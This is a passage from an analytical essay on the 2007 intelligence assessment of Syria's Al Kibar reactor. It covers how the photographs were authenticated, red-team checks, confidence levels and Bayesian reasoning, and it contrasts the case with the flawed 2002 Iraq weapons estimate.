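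Another photograph shows a steel liner before workers installed it in the concrete vessel. Small pipes cover the outside of the liner. Water flowing through them would have protected the concrete from the reactor's heat and radiation. The liner would have kept the carbon dioxide from leaking out through the concrete. An industrial furnace might also need a cooled steel shell, but another photograph shows the liner installed inside reinforced concrete. Thick concrete is a common way to shield people from neutrons and gamma rays, and a furnace doesn't need that shielding.

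The officials said the vessel was similar to Yongbyon's in technology and configuration. But their video did not describe Yongbyon's liner, so outsiders could not check this comparison the way they could check the one between the tubes.

The building also had heavily shielded rooms for heat exchangers. In a reactor of this type, hot carbon dioxide from the core passes through heat exchangers, where it heats water. The gas picks up radioactivity in the core, so the heat exchangers have to be behind heavy concrete, as they do at Yongbyon. Power stations and chemical works also have heat exchangers, but do not usually shield them this way.

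Finally, the officials identified what was probably a pool for spent fuel, like the one at Yongbyon. The water in such a pool cools the fuel rods and shields people nearby from their radiation. The identification was only probable because an empty concrete basin can serve many purposes, and analysts interpreted this one mainly from its position near the reactor vessel.

The officials said the shielded rooms and the pool were consistent with gas-cooled reactors in general, and did not claim that either was unique to Yongbyon. These features therefore supported the conclusion that the building was a reactor, but did little to show whose design it was.

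No official said that any of the photographs showed graphite or uranium fuel. Analysts evidently inferred the graphite from the vessel and the tubes. The inference was reasonable, but less direct than identifying the steel liner from a photograph of it.

The photographs also gave little evidence of what Syria wanted the plutonium for. According to Makovsky, the Mossad's analysts thought that the only purpose of such a reactor was to make a bomb. The Americans had low confidence on this point, and pictures of a tube or a vessel could not have raised it much, because the reactor would have looked the same whatever Syria planned to do with the plutonium. The officials argued that it was ill-suited to research, but Crail noted in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that they said only that it was less suitable than facilities Syria already had. The White House's *Statement by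 the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but did not convey how limited the evidence was.

### The false walls and roof

The photographs of the outside showed why the building had looked like a featureless cube in satellite images. After finishing the main reactor hall, the Syrians covered it with a light roof and thin curtain walls, which carry no weight. Before that, the building's outline resembled that of the reactor building at Yongbyon. The video showed the two side by side, and then showed how much the new walls had changed Al Kibar's appearance.

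Der Spiegel's description of the photographs, in Salon, gives a similar sequence. At first the site looked like a treehouse on stilts. Later pictures showed concrete piers and roofs, and eventually the whole thing looked as if someone had put a shoebox over it. Not every detail is reliable, because the description has pipes running to a pumping station on the Euphrates in the earliest picture, which the magazine dates to about 2002, some five years before Hayden's date for the pipes.

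The Syrians also put up an earth mound that hid the reactor building from people at the bottom of the canyon, while the roof and walls hid the building's shape from satellites.

The false walls were more informative than most signs of secrecy because they hid the particular feature a foreign analyst might have recognised. The Syrians, or their North Korean advisers, probably knew that American analysts had studied the outline of the Yongbyon building for years.

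The disguise nearly worked. The only good overhead images in the archive showed the building after the walls and roof had gone up, so the handheld photographs were the only known record of its earlier shape. This made them extremely valuable, but analysts could not check the most important ones against old satellite images.

### Tying the photographs to the building

A photograph of a reactor under construction does not show where the reactor is. According to Shoval and Limor, Israel first confirmed that Syria was building a nuclear facility and then considered several places before settling on the cube. This is hard to reconcile with Yadlin and Siman-Tov's account, in which military intelligence had picked out the cube earlier, unless the cube was then one of several suspected sites. In either case, someone had to show that the pictures were taken inside the cube.

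The Americans had further reasons to be careful. The evidence came from Israel, which soon asked the United States to bomb the building. American agencies had also been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Polymeropoulos, who was at the CIA at the time, recalls in *Book Review* that after Iraq, Bush could not possibly have ordered a strike based on a foreign service's reporting alone. A former official told Makovsky that Bush's instruction was "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure."

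CIA analysts compared the handheld photographs with overhead imagery of the site. An official told reporters that the windows, doors and holes in the walls all matched. Many buildings have similar windows, but a whole set of openings in the right positions made it very unlikely that the photographs showed some other building.

This comparison covered only the outside of the building. The reactor parts were inside, and a picture of them could in principle have come from somewhere else, including Yongbyon itself. The more closely the two reactors resembled each other, the harder it would have been to tell their pictures apart. Analysts therefore needed to connect the interior pictures to the exterior ones.

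The official described one such connection, which began at a kind of crawl space behind the tubes in an interior photograph. Analysts used other photographs to trace a path from the crawl space to a wall, then to the wall's windows and a ventilation duct that came out through one of them. Overhead imagery showed the same window in the right place, with the duct coming out of it. This is much better evidence than a general likeness between the inside and the outside, because each picture overlapped with the next.

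The handheld photographs also overcame the building's disguise, because analysts could match its later features to satellite pictures and then work backwards through the photographs to earlier stages of construction.

Analysts also used features and dimensions from the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the facility. The officials did not explain how they tested it, but such a model can expose contradictions. If the reactor vessel had been too wide for the hall, or the hall too tall for the building measured by satellite, at least one picture would have been false or misread.

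However, a model made from photographs cannot prove that the photographs are genuine, because a careful forger would keep the measurements consistent. To test the photographs, analysts had to compare the model with independent evidence. They did this with overhead imagery in 2007, and again after the strike, when demolition exposed concrete structures where the model had placed them.

The CIA then sought other opinions. According to Makovsky's source, a former senior American official, it passed the photographs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the government's imagery and mapping analysts, which judged both the handheld and the overhead pictures to be valid. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an unnamed outside specialist in nuclear proliferation agreed. A CIA red team also examined the case.

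The imagery specialists among these reviewers could look for signs of tampering and check whether shapes and angles matched across pictures. Nuclear engineers could judge whether the parts would work together as a reactor, which a forger without engineering training might get wrong.

Their agreement should still not count as several independent confirmations, since they all examined the same photographs. An engineer would probably have caught an image analyst's error, such as mistaking a boiler for a reactor vessel, but the reviewers might all have been fooled if a government with its own nuclear engineers had forged the whole set. Some of them may also have known their colleagues' views before reaching their own conclusions, since Hayden said that officers from the CIA, the Department of Energy, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and other agencies had come together "as a team".

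In April 2008 Hayden showed the images to David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright knew the dimensions of the Yongbyon reactor and compared it with Al Kibar at various stages. He told Der Spiegel that there were no longer "any serious doubts" that Al Kibar was a reactor. Albright had less reason than a government employee to agree with the CIA, but he too was relying on the photographs from the Mossad.

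A forgery was nevertheless unlikely. The forger would have had to build or simulate a reactor at several stages of construction, in dozens of pictures, and match its windows and ducts to satellite images of a real building. Israel had the expertise and the satellites to attempt this, but it would have taken an enormous risk by deceiving the United States, its most important ally, which was watching the same building with its own satellites.

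### Why the likeness to Yongbyon was not separate evidence

The evidence that the building resembled Yongbyon came largely from the handheld photographs, so it was not a separate indicator. The false walls hid the building's outline from satellites, and the roof hid the tubes.

If the photographs had been fakes, their resemblance to the Yongbyon reactor would have shown only that the forger knew what Yongbyon looked like. Lewis illustrated his post with two pictures of the top of the Yongbyon core, both originally from the IAEA, and a government forger could easily have found similar ones.

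If the photographs were genuinely of Al Kibar, the tubes, liner and concrete vessel in them were enough to show that the building was a reactor. Its resemblance to Yongbyon helped analysts identify the type of reactor and estimate its size, but could add little to their certainty that it was one.

On either supposition, then, once analysts had taken the photographs into account, the resemblance added little to the judgement that the building was a reactor (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). That judgement depended almost entirely on whether the photographs were authentic. The overhead imagery was therefore crucial, even though it had never shown a reactor, because it came from American satellites and confirmed details that could have been wrong in the photographs.

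Hayden later played down this dependence. He said the CIA would soon have reached the same conclusion without the foreign report, because in the spring of 2007 workers laid pipes for a massive cooling system to the Euphrates. The pipes were indeed evidence independent of Othman's computer, since satellites could see them. They also ruled out most innocent explanations, because the site had no turbines or fuel storage, which an oil-fired power station would need, and no pipes leading away from it for irrigation or water treatment.

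Still, Hayden's claim that there would have been "little doubt" is probably too strong. The pipes would have shown that something in the building needed a great deal of cooling, and a reactor would have been the leading explanation, but analysts would not have known its type or seen its vessel. The officials at the briefing said that the information obtained in the spring of 2007 had "made it conclusive", which suggests that the photographs mattered more than Hayden allowed. Lewis said of the speech that he was inherently suspicious of accounts so full of the agency's own heroism and good judgement.

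When the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, it relied partly on dimensions taken from the ground photographs and satellite imagery, as NTI explains. Its environmental samples and its study of the water pumping equipment depended less on the photographs. So did the visit in August 2026, when inspectors saw cooling infrastructure that they described as consistent with a reactor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

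### North Korean help and the Calder Hall objection

The resemblance mattered more to the question of who had helped Syria. The officials stated three times in their video that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the past 35 years. If so, only North Koreans had recent experience of building one, and a Syrian reactor of the same type suggested that they had helped.

A reporter objected that this was "a Calder Hall reactor", whose design had long been available, and asked whether Syria could have obtained the technology without help from individuals. Without discussing the design, the official cited ten years of evidence of cooperation between Syria and North Korea, and events since the strike that had strengthened the belief that North Koreans had worked at the site.

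The reporter had found a real weakness in the 35-year claim, which covers who had built such reactors but not who was able to. If Yongbyon's director was telling the truth, North Korea designed its first reactor from published British work without foreign help. A claim of this kind made just before that reactor was finished would have ruled North Korea out. Commenting on Hayden's speech, Lewis said the judgement about North Korean help seemed to rest on Al Kibar's resemblance to Yongbyon, which was in many ways a copy itself. He wondered whether analysts were underestimating what Syrians could do on their own.

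The design's British origin is still consistent with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence believed that North Korea had built the reactor and had copied an outdated British model from the 1950s, according to BICOM, a British organisation that publishes briefings on Israel. To tell whether North Korea had helped or Syria had worked independently, analysts needed features that Al Kibar shared with Yongbyon but not with Calder Hall.

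Size may be one feature that Al Kibar shared with Yongbyon but not with Calder Hall. The American analysts assessed Al Kibar as similar to Yongbyon in size and capacity, while each of the Calder Hall reactors was several times as powerful as Yongbyon's. Syrian engineers working only from British plans would have had to scale them down, and they could easily have chosen a different size from Yongbyon's. The arrangement of the tubes may be another shared feature, but the officials never published a detailed comparison of all three designs.

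Even a perfect match with Yongbyon would have shown only which reactor the builders copied, not necessarily that North Koreans helped them, because the builders could have obtained the drawings without the engineers. The visits by Yongbyon staff and the attempt to buy a reactor component, which came from other sources, were better evidence of practical help. Together they made North Korean involvement by far the most likely explanation. At the time of the strike, the Americans had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, which seems about right for a conclusion that depended so much on inference.

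According to Makovsky, the photographs showed North Korean workers, which would have answered most of the reporter's objection. Melman adds that some showed Othman with North Korean scientists. Yet the American officials offered reporters nothing better than the street photograph.

Three explanations could reconcile these accounts. The workers may have been hard to identify, since it is harder to prove that a stranger in overalls is North Korean than to identify a known official like Chon. The CIA may also have held back clearer pictures to protect a source. Or Makovsky's informants may have confused the street photograph with the construction photographs. The first explanation best fits the official's hesitant answer. If it is correct, the photographs were weaker evidence of North Korea's role than Makovsky implies.

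## April to September 2007: what the analysts concluded and how sure they were

On 17 June 2007, Michael Hayden briefed President Bush on Al Kibar in the White House residence, which kept the meeting off the president's public schedule. A CIA-led team had been working on the Israeli photographs since April. Hayden gave Bush four judgements, each with its own confidence level.

| Judgement | Confidence level at the time of the strike | Main grounds |
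|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Handheld photographs that matched overhead imagery, and the cooling pipes |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | Visits by Yongbyon staff, purchases and other reports |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium | The likeness to Yongbyon, and North Korean nuclear officials in the region |
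| Syria meant the reactor for a weapons programme | Low | No other sensible use, but no other part of a weapons programme either |

Confidence in the third conclusion rose after the strike. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, officials said that North Korean advisers had probably helped Syria assess the damage, and that a high-level North Korean delegation had met people from the secret programme. Confidence in the fourth conclusion was still low in April 2008.

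Later accounts sometimes get the confidence levels wrong. *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book on the strike, says Hayden presented the first three judgements with high confidence. This is probably a mistake. In 2008 the officials gave the third judgement medium confidence. The journalist Bob Woodward also reported it as medium, and Hayden quoted his version in 2011 without correcting it.

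The photographs also affected the second judgement. Elliott Abrams, who was Bush's deputy national security adviser for the Middle East, described this with three other former officials in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011). They wrote that analysts had low confidence in any nuclear cooperation until Israel produced its pictures, because the analysts had no hard evidence. This low confidence is compatible with the analysts' view in 2003 that the contacts were probably nuclear, though a reader who heard only "low confidence" might not have guessed that they held that view.

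### Why officials believed in a weapons purpose but graded it low

Hayden told Bush that Al Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but in the same briefing he gave that judgement low confidence. He defended both the judgement and the rating in a Washington Post article, which the Bangor Daily News reprinted as *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011). His analysts could think of no other use for the building, and he did not see why Syria would have taken such a risk for anything less than a bomb. But they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme.

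The analysts knew of no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar, had found no group of scientists working on a warhead, and could not say where the reactor's fuel would come from. When a reporter asked in 2008 whether Syria was mining its own uranium, officials had nothing they could share.

Analysts could infer less about weapons from the missing fuel than from the other two gaps, reprocessing and warhead work, which are more directly connected to building a bomb. A peaceful reactor also needs fuel, so the lack of it was a reason to doubt that Al Kibar was ready to run, whatever its purpose.

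Jeffrey Lewis did not see why failing to find these plants had reassured anyone. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), he asked whether the agencies might simply not have known where the plants were. He cited a 1978 report by the General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor, on how a country might build a reprocessing plant quickly and in secret. Abrams and colleagues add that the CIA suspected three other Syrian sites were linked to Al Kibar.

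Hayden would probably have accepted much of this. In Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, an interview about his memoir, he said he could not be certain that Syria had no reprocessing plant or weapons group, only that neither he nor the Israelis had proof of one. His grade was therefore low because evidence was missing, not because there were signs of a peaceful purpose.

Many people missed the distinction. *Cloak and stagger*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited the wording as an example of the CIA's "linguistic fumbling". Kelley (2015) wrote in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* that American intelligence had assessed the building as a reactor with low confidence, but the low confidence applied to a different judgement.

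Woodward suggested that Hayden had a motive for stressing the low grade. According to the Woodward passage that Lewis quotes, Hayden later told others that he had shaped his presentation to discourage a pre-emptive strike, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden replied in his article that intelligence officers do not do that. He thought Woodward might have misread the words "No core, no war" on a coin that CIA staff had made after the strike. The staff meant that the reactor had to go and that removing it must not start a regional war.

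Hayden did have opinions about policy, and told Ynet that the United States had more or less used up its "preemptive attack chips". But the agencies had almost no information on reprocessing and warheads, which is enough to explain the grade without politics.

### Testing other explanations

In a 2008 speech reproduced by Arms Control Wonk, Hayden said the analysts listed other possible uses for the building and looked for facts that contradicted each one. This is more useful than looking for supporting facts, because a large building in a remote canyon fits several explanations about equally well. Hayden said the reactor explanation was the hardest to refute.

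The site had no power lines, turbines or fuel tanks, which ruled out a power station. An irrigation or water treatment system would send water from the Euphrates on to fields or users, but Al Kibar's system returned its water to the river. Analysts could check most of these points with satellite images, without relying on the pictures from Othman's computer.

Research was harder to rule out as the purpose, because a research reactor needs no turbines or power lines. The officials said Syria already had better facilities for research. Abrams and colleagues also cite the secrecy, since Syria could have built a civilian reactor openly. That is a good argument, but Syria had some reason to hide even a peaceful reactor, because Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though Iraq had declared it to the IAEA. The secrecy and the design make a stronger case together, because a country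 that wanted only research had little reason to choose a reactor so well suited to making plutonium.

The analysts then asked whether the reactor belonged to Syria. North Korea had promised to shut down its Yongbyon reactor and might have built a secret replacement abroad. The timing fit, because an agreement with the United States had already frozen Yongbyon when construction began at Al Kibar in 2001. North Korean ownership would also have explained why Syria had no reprocessing plant, since North Korea could have shipped the used fuel home for reprocessing.

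According to Hayden, the analysts worked very hard on this hypothesis before rejecting it. The officials told reporters that the reactor was "in Syria for Syria" and that North Korea had helped for cash. They called the evidence overwhelming but described none of it, so outsiders cannot judge how firmly the analysts had excluded a North Korean reactor. They said equally little about the possibility that Syria owned the reactor and paid North Korea to reprocess the fuel. That arrangement would have explained the missing reprocessing plant, and the reactor would still have been for weapons.

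### The red team and the fake reactor

Hayden wanted more people to check the case, but each new reviewer made a leak more likely. He settled on two small reviews. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes them, based on interviews with senior Bush officials.

For the first, the agencies gave handheld and overhead pictures to a private-sector analyst who had a top-secret clearance and long experience of monitoring nuclear programmes. They did not say where the building was. Within a few days the analyst told them, "That's a North Korean reactor." Withholding the location was sensible because it kept what the agencies knew about Syria's visitors from Yongbyon from swaying the analyst.

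Zenko calls this analyst a red team, but officials had asked the analyst to make the case that the building *was* a reactor, so this was closer to a second opinion. The analyst may also be the outside proliferation specialist Makovsky mentions, in which case the two accounts describe the same check.

The second review was a conventional red team. Hayden chose senior analysts from the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence and arms control who had not worked on Al Kibar, gave them all the evidence and told them to prove that the building was something else. Over about a week they considered a chemical weapons plant or store, a missile or rocket facility, and a secret vanity project of Bashar al-Assad's. They had particular trouble explaining the photographs of the interior. The alternative that best fitted the evidence was that Assad had ordered a mock-up because, for some reason, he wanted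 someone to bomb it. A former official told Makovsky that the team's answer was that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

Photographs could not have ruled out a good enough fake, because it would have had the same tubes, steel liner and false walls as a real reactor. The same photographs would have been about as likely in either case. The red team could dismiss the idea only because it was so improbable to begin with. Syria would have had to spend years building a decoy, disguise it from satellites, and hope that a foreign intelligence service would still find it.

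Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, told Zenko that the exercise gave the officials who had to decide more confidence that the building was a reactor, because no other explanation was plausible. The exercise was less thorough and less helpful on the other judgements, which had weaker evidence. Hayden writes in his memoir that he also asked the red team to argue that North Korea was not involved and that the reactor was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon. On weapons, Zenko reports only that the reviewers found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead, which the CIA already knew.

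### The water pipeline

In early August 2007, workers finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house that would cool the reactor. One set of pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank. Pumps would push water from the tank through the heat exchangers, and a separate pipeline would carry the hot water back to the river.

The pipes had been independent evidence of a reactor since the spring. Their completion mattered mainly for timing, because Syria now had no visible construction left to do. The officials assessed that the reactor could start at any time, though they thought it would more likely need weeks or months of testing first. Satellites could give little further warning, because the next sign might have been warm water flowing into the Euphrates from a reactor that was already running.

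This assessment assumed that Syria had fuel or could get it quickly. Lewis wondered whether officials had privately concluded that Syria had no reasonable prospect of getting any, which would explain why most of them opposed a strike. But he did not see how anyone could be confident of that conclusion. The officials said they had to assume the worst, and the uranium metal that inspectors found in 2026 suggests this was wise.

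According to Makovsky, an Israeli special-operations unit got within a mile of the site in June, took photographs and brought back soil samples. Ynet reports that the samples were meant to show whether the reactor had started operating.

The pipeline did nothing for the weapons judgement, since a peaceful reactor of this size would need cooling too.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the pieces of evidence combine. American intelligence published no odds for Al Kibar, and reasonable analysts would have chosen different numbers. Suppose that, before any evidence, the odds that Syria was secretly building a reactor were 1 to 50.

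| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a reactor afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Contacts with North Korean nuclear staff | 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| The large unidentified building | 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| The authenticated photographs | 500 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The ratio for the contacts is modest because they might have concerned some other nuclear project, and the ratio for the building is lower still because a wide search often turns up something odd. Before the photographs, a reactor was worth investigating but still improbable, and the photographs provided most of the evidence for one.

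Now suppose an analyst also counts the building's likeness to Yongbyon, with a likelihood ratio of 20. This is a mistake, because the likeness comes from photographs that the analyst has already counted, so the odds should stay at 100 to 1. Instead they rise to 2,000 to 1. The probability goes up by less than one percentage point, to 99.95 per cent, but the apparent chance of being wrong falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. That difference might matter a great deal to a president deciding whether to bomb another country.

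The possibility of forgery also limits the ratio for the photographs. The next table shows how that limit changes with the chance that convincing fakes would reach the analysts if there were no reactor. It starts from odds of 1 to 5, based on the evidence from the contacts and the building.

| Chance of convincing fakes if there is no reactor | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible odds of a reactor | Probability |
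|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The true ratio would be below these upper limits, because the Mossad could easily have failed to obtain any pictures even if the reactor was real. If its chance of success was one in ten, a ratio of 500 would require the chance of convincing fakes to be one in 5,000.

Authentication made a forgery much less probable, which raised this limit but did not remove it. Hayden told Ynet that his experts had doubts about one picture, in which someone might have digitally altered the writing on the side of a truck. Such a change would not mean that the reactor vessel was fake, but it is a reason not to treat the chance of forgery as zero.

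The pipeline could raise the odds of a reactor past the limit because American satellites had photographed it independently. If such pipes were ten times as likely with a reactor as without one, the odds would rise from 100 to 1 to 1,000 to 1.

The same photographs did much less to show that Syria had a reactor for weapons. Suppose analysts thought there was an 80 per cent chance that such a reactor, if it existed, was for weapons. Before the photographs, the probability of a reactor for weapons was 80 per cent of 17 per cent, or about 13 per cent. Afterwards it was 80 per cent of 99 per cent, or about 79 per cent. The photographs multiplied the odds of a reactor by 500, but the odds of a reactor for weapons by only about 25. All of the rise to 79 per cent came from learning that the reactor was real, so more pictures of the reactor could not have raised the probability above 80 per cent.

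To put the probability that the reactor was for weapons above 80 per cent, analysts needed a different kind of evidence, such as a reprocessing plant. Failing to find one should have lowered the figure only slightly. Suppose they had a one-in-four chance of finding such a plant by the summer of 2007 if a weapons programme existed, and no chance if it did not. Even with a weapons programme, they would then have found nothing three times in four, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, or from 80 to 75 per cent.

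Given these numbers, Lewis was right that the missing plant should not have reassured anyone. Hayden's low confidence rating was also reasonable, because the 75 per cent estimate would have depended almost entirely on an argument about Syria's motives, and one good piece of evidence could have changed it a great deal in either direction.

### Bush's refusal and Israel's decision

Abrams took notes at the meetings with Bush and described the meetings in a Commentary article, which the blogger R.O. (2013) reprinted in *Iran closer than ever to nuclear bomb*. Abrams recalls no debate about the basic facts. Abrams and colleagues say that senior officials, including Hayden, also agreed early on about Syria's intentions. The officials disagreed about what to do.

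Vice-President Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. When Bush asked on 17 June whether anyone agreed, nobody raised a hand. Abrams wanted Israel to bomb it, while Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, argued for diplomacy. The CIA also looked at sabotage, but its deputy director, Stephen Kappes, told the White House that it would probably fail, according to Zenko.

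Bush chose diplomacy. He planned to reveal the reactor at the IAEA, take the matter to the UN Security Council and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping military force in reserve. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, quoted in AFP's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site* (2010), he explains that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program".

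Hayden had told Bush that it was a weapons programme, but could not give him enough evidence to defend that judgement in public. Abrams says Bush expected the words "low confidence" to leak, and agrees that critics would then have attacked Bush for bombing despite that assessment. After the failure over Iraq's weapons, Bush would have found it very hard to answer those critics.

The low grade was only one reason for the refusal. Bush wrote that bombing a country without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback", and American troops were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hayden remembers him concluding that the danger was not imminent. Zenko thinks Bush was most worried about the risks of another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. Abrams argues against relying too heavily on the grade to explain the refusal, because fear of a leak could explain why Bush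 would not bomb the reactor himself, but not why he also urged Israel to hold back. The grade most likely gave an already reluctant president a strong reason to refuse.

Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July with his decision. According to Abrams, Olmert replied at once that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor and would act if the United States did not. Bush remembered a less direct answer, in which Olmert called the American strategy "very disturbing". Bush did not try to stop Israel from acting. Doran, following Katz, writes that Bush promised the United States would not get in Israel's way, but Bush wrote that Olmert had not asked for a green light and that he had not given one.

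According to Yadlin and Siman-Tov, the two governments had shared all their information but interpreted it differently and had different things at stake. The Americans thought that even with a finished reactor, Syria would still be some way from a bomb, because it would need time to separate plutonium and develop a missile that could carry a warhead. Israel already saw a reactor in a hostile neighbouring country as an unacceptable threat.

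Israel also had an earlier deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. Makovsky reports that Ehud Barak, who became defence minister that June, told the cabinet a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river, and that he wanted more time to prepare for a Syrian response. Olmert persuaded most of the ministers that waiting was too dangerous.

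Israel could therefore act on the first judgement, in which both countries' analysts had high confidence. It was unwilling to let Syria have the reactor at all, so it did not need to know whether Syria had a reprocessing plant. Bush thought he needed the fourth judgement, because he would have had to explain to Congress and the public why the United States had attacked a country that had not attacked it.

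Israel still had to judge how Assad would react. Hayden's analysts expected him to go to war, because he had been forced to withdraw his army from Lebanon in 2005 and could not risk another humiliation. Dagan thought Assad would do nothing if Israel kept quiet, since retaliating would draw attention to a reactor he had hidden from the IAEA and even from his Russian allies. Hayden later admitted that Dagan had been right. On 5 September the Israeli security cabinet voted for the strike, with one minister abstaining, and the aircraft took off shortly before midnight.

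## Why this assessment held up when the 2002 Iraq assessment did not

The American and Israeli governments disagreed about bombing Al Kibar, but both were sure it was a reactor, and they were right. Less than five years earlier, American agencies had been just as sure of their mistaken judgment that Iraq had biological weapons.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate concluding that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, had probably stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no significant stockpiles and no mobile plants, and concluded that Iraq had given up its nuclear programme in 1991.

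President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong with the Iraq assessment. In its 2005 *Case Study*, the commission blamed a shortage of good intelligence, unvetted sources, and analysts who had let a reasonable suspicion become a presumption, rather than bad luck. If the commission was right, the Al Kibar assessment may have held up because analysts had learned to work differently.

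### Aluminium tubes and reactor parts

The nuclear case against Iraq rested mainly on its attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. American agencies learned of the attempt in March 2001. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy thought Iraq more likely wanted them as casings for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

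The order was also strangely large for a centrifuge programme. The Department of Energy calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with such rotors to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country with a secret programme had ever run.

At Al Kibar, analysts had pictures of the reactor itself, which was a great advantage, but seeing an object is not always enough to identify it. American agencies had samples of the aluminium tubes from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq and still misjudged their purpose. In spring 2003, coalition forces captured two trailers that the CIA described as probable mobile plants for making biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

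The photographs of Al Kibar were better evidence than Iraq's order for aluminium tubes because hardly anything except a reactor has a grid of tubes running through a thick concrete floor. Iraq was making 81-millimetre rockets whether or not it also had a secret centrifuge programme, so it was about as likely to order rocket tubes in either case, which put the order's likelihood ratio close to 1. Iraq had asked for oddly strict tolerances, which might have raised the ratio a little. But the Department of Energy pointed out that the tolerances were looser than centrifuge makers usually want, and the Survey Group later heard that Iraqi engineers had tightened them to make the rockets more accurate and to satisfy a demanding boss.

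The judgement that Al Kibar was meant for weapons had more in common with the Iraq case. Nobody had a photograph of a reprocessing plant or a warhead, so analysts had to infer Syria's purpose from what the reactor could do.

### Checking the sources

Most of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Officers there never tried to find out whether he was reliable. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that vetting him was the analysts' job.

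The foreign service refused to let the CIA interview Curveball until 2004, but analysts could still have checked part of his story. He had described trailers driving along a path at one site, but satellite images showed a wall across that path. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

Analysts gave more weight to images that supported Curveball's account. American intelligence had confirmed that some of the facilities he described existed and had the layout he claimed. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been to the sites, not that he knew of any biological weapons work there.

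Her objection also applies to Al Kibar, where matching the windows and doors showed only that someone had photographed the right building. The CIA could answer that objection in 2007 because overlapping photographs connected the reactor to a window visible from above. In the Iraq case, analysts had only Curveball's word for what happened inside the plants.

American experts could also examine the photographs directly. With Curveball, the Americans relied on another service's reports of what he had said, so they had to trust both him and the people questioning him.

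A closer parallel to the photographs is a set of documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. CIA analysts did not obtain them until months later, and had not checked whether they were genuine when Bush mentioned Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. One gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting, dating it Wednesday 7 July 2000 when 7 July was a Friday.

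In 2007 the CIA began to authenticate the Israeli photographs as soon as it received them. This improvement was not due to luck, since the CIA could have checked the Niger documents just as promptly and would probably have found the errors within days.

### Alternatives and contrary evidence

Before the October 2002 estimate, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The specifications would have helped show whether the tubes were rocket casings. The agency rejected the suggestion because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The army's specialists in conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, even though the Department of Energy had published them within the government a year earlier.

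Analysts also treated facts that did not support their view as evidence for it. They took the price of the tubes, up to $17.50 each, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a similar tube with looser tolerances. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA and army analysts called this a cover story. They therefore counted Iraq's denial as evidence of a centrifuge programme, although an innocent Iraq would have denied it too.

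In 2007, by contrast, Hayden's analysts tried to refute each explanation for the building, and a red team argued that it was not a reactor. The analysts also treated missing evidence differently from those who had assessed Iraq. A CIA memorandum on Iraq's mobile plants said that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". When analysts found no reprocessing plant in Syria, they assigned low confidence to the judgement that the reactor was for weapons.

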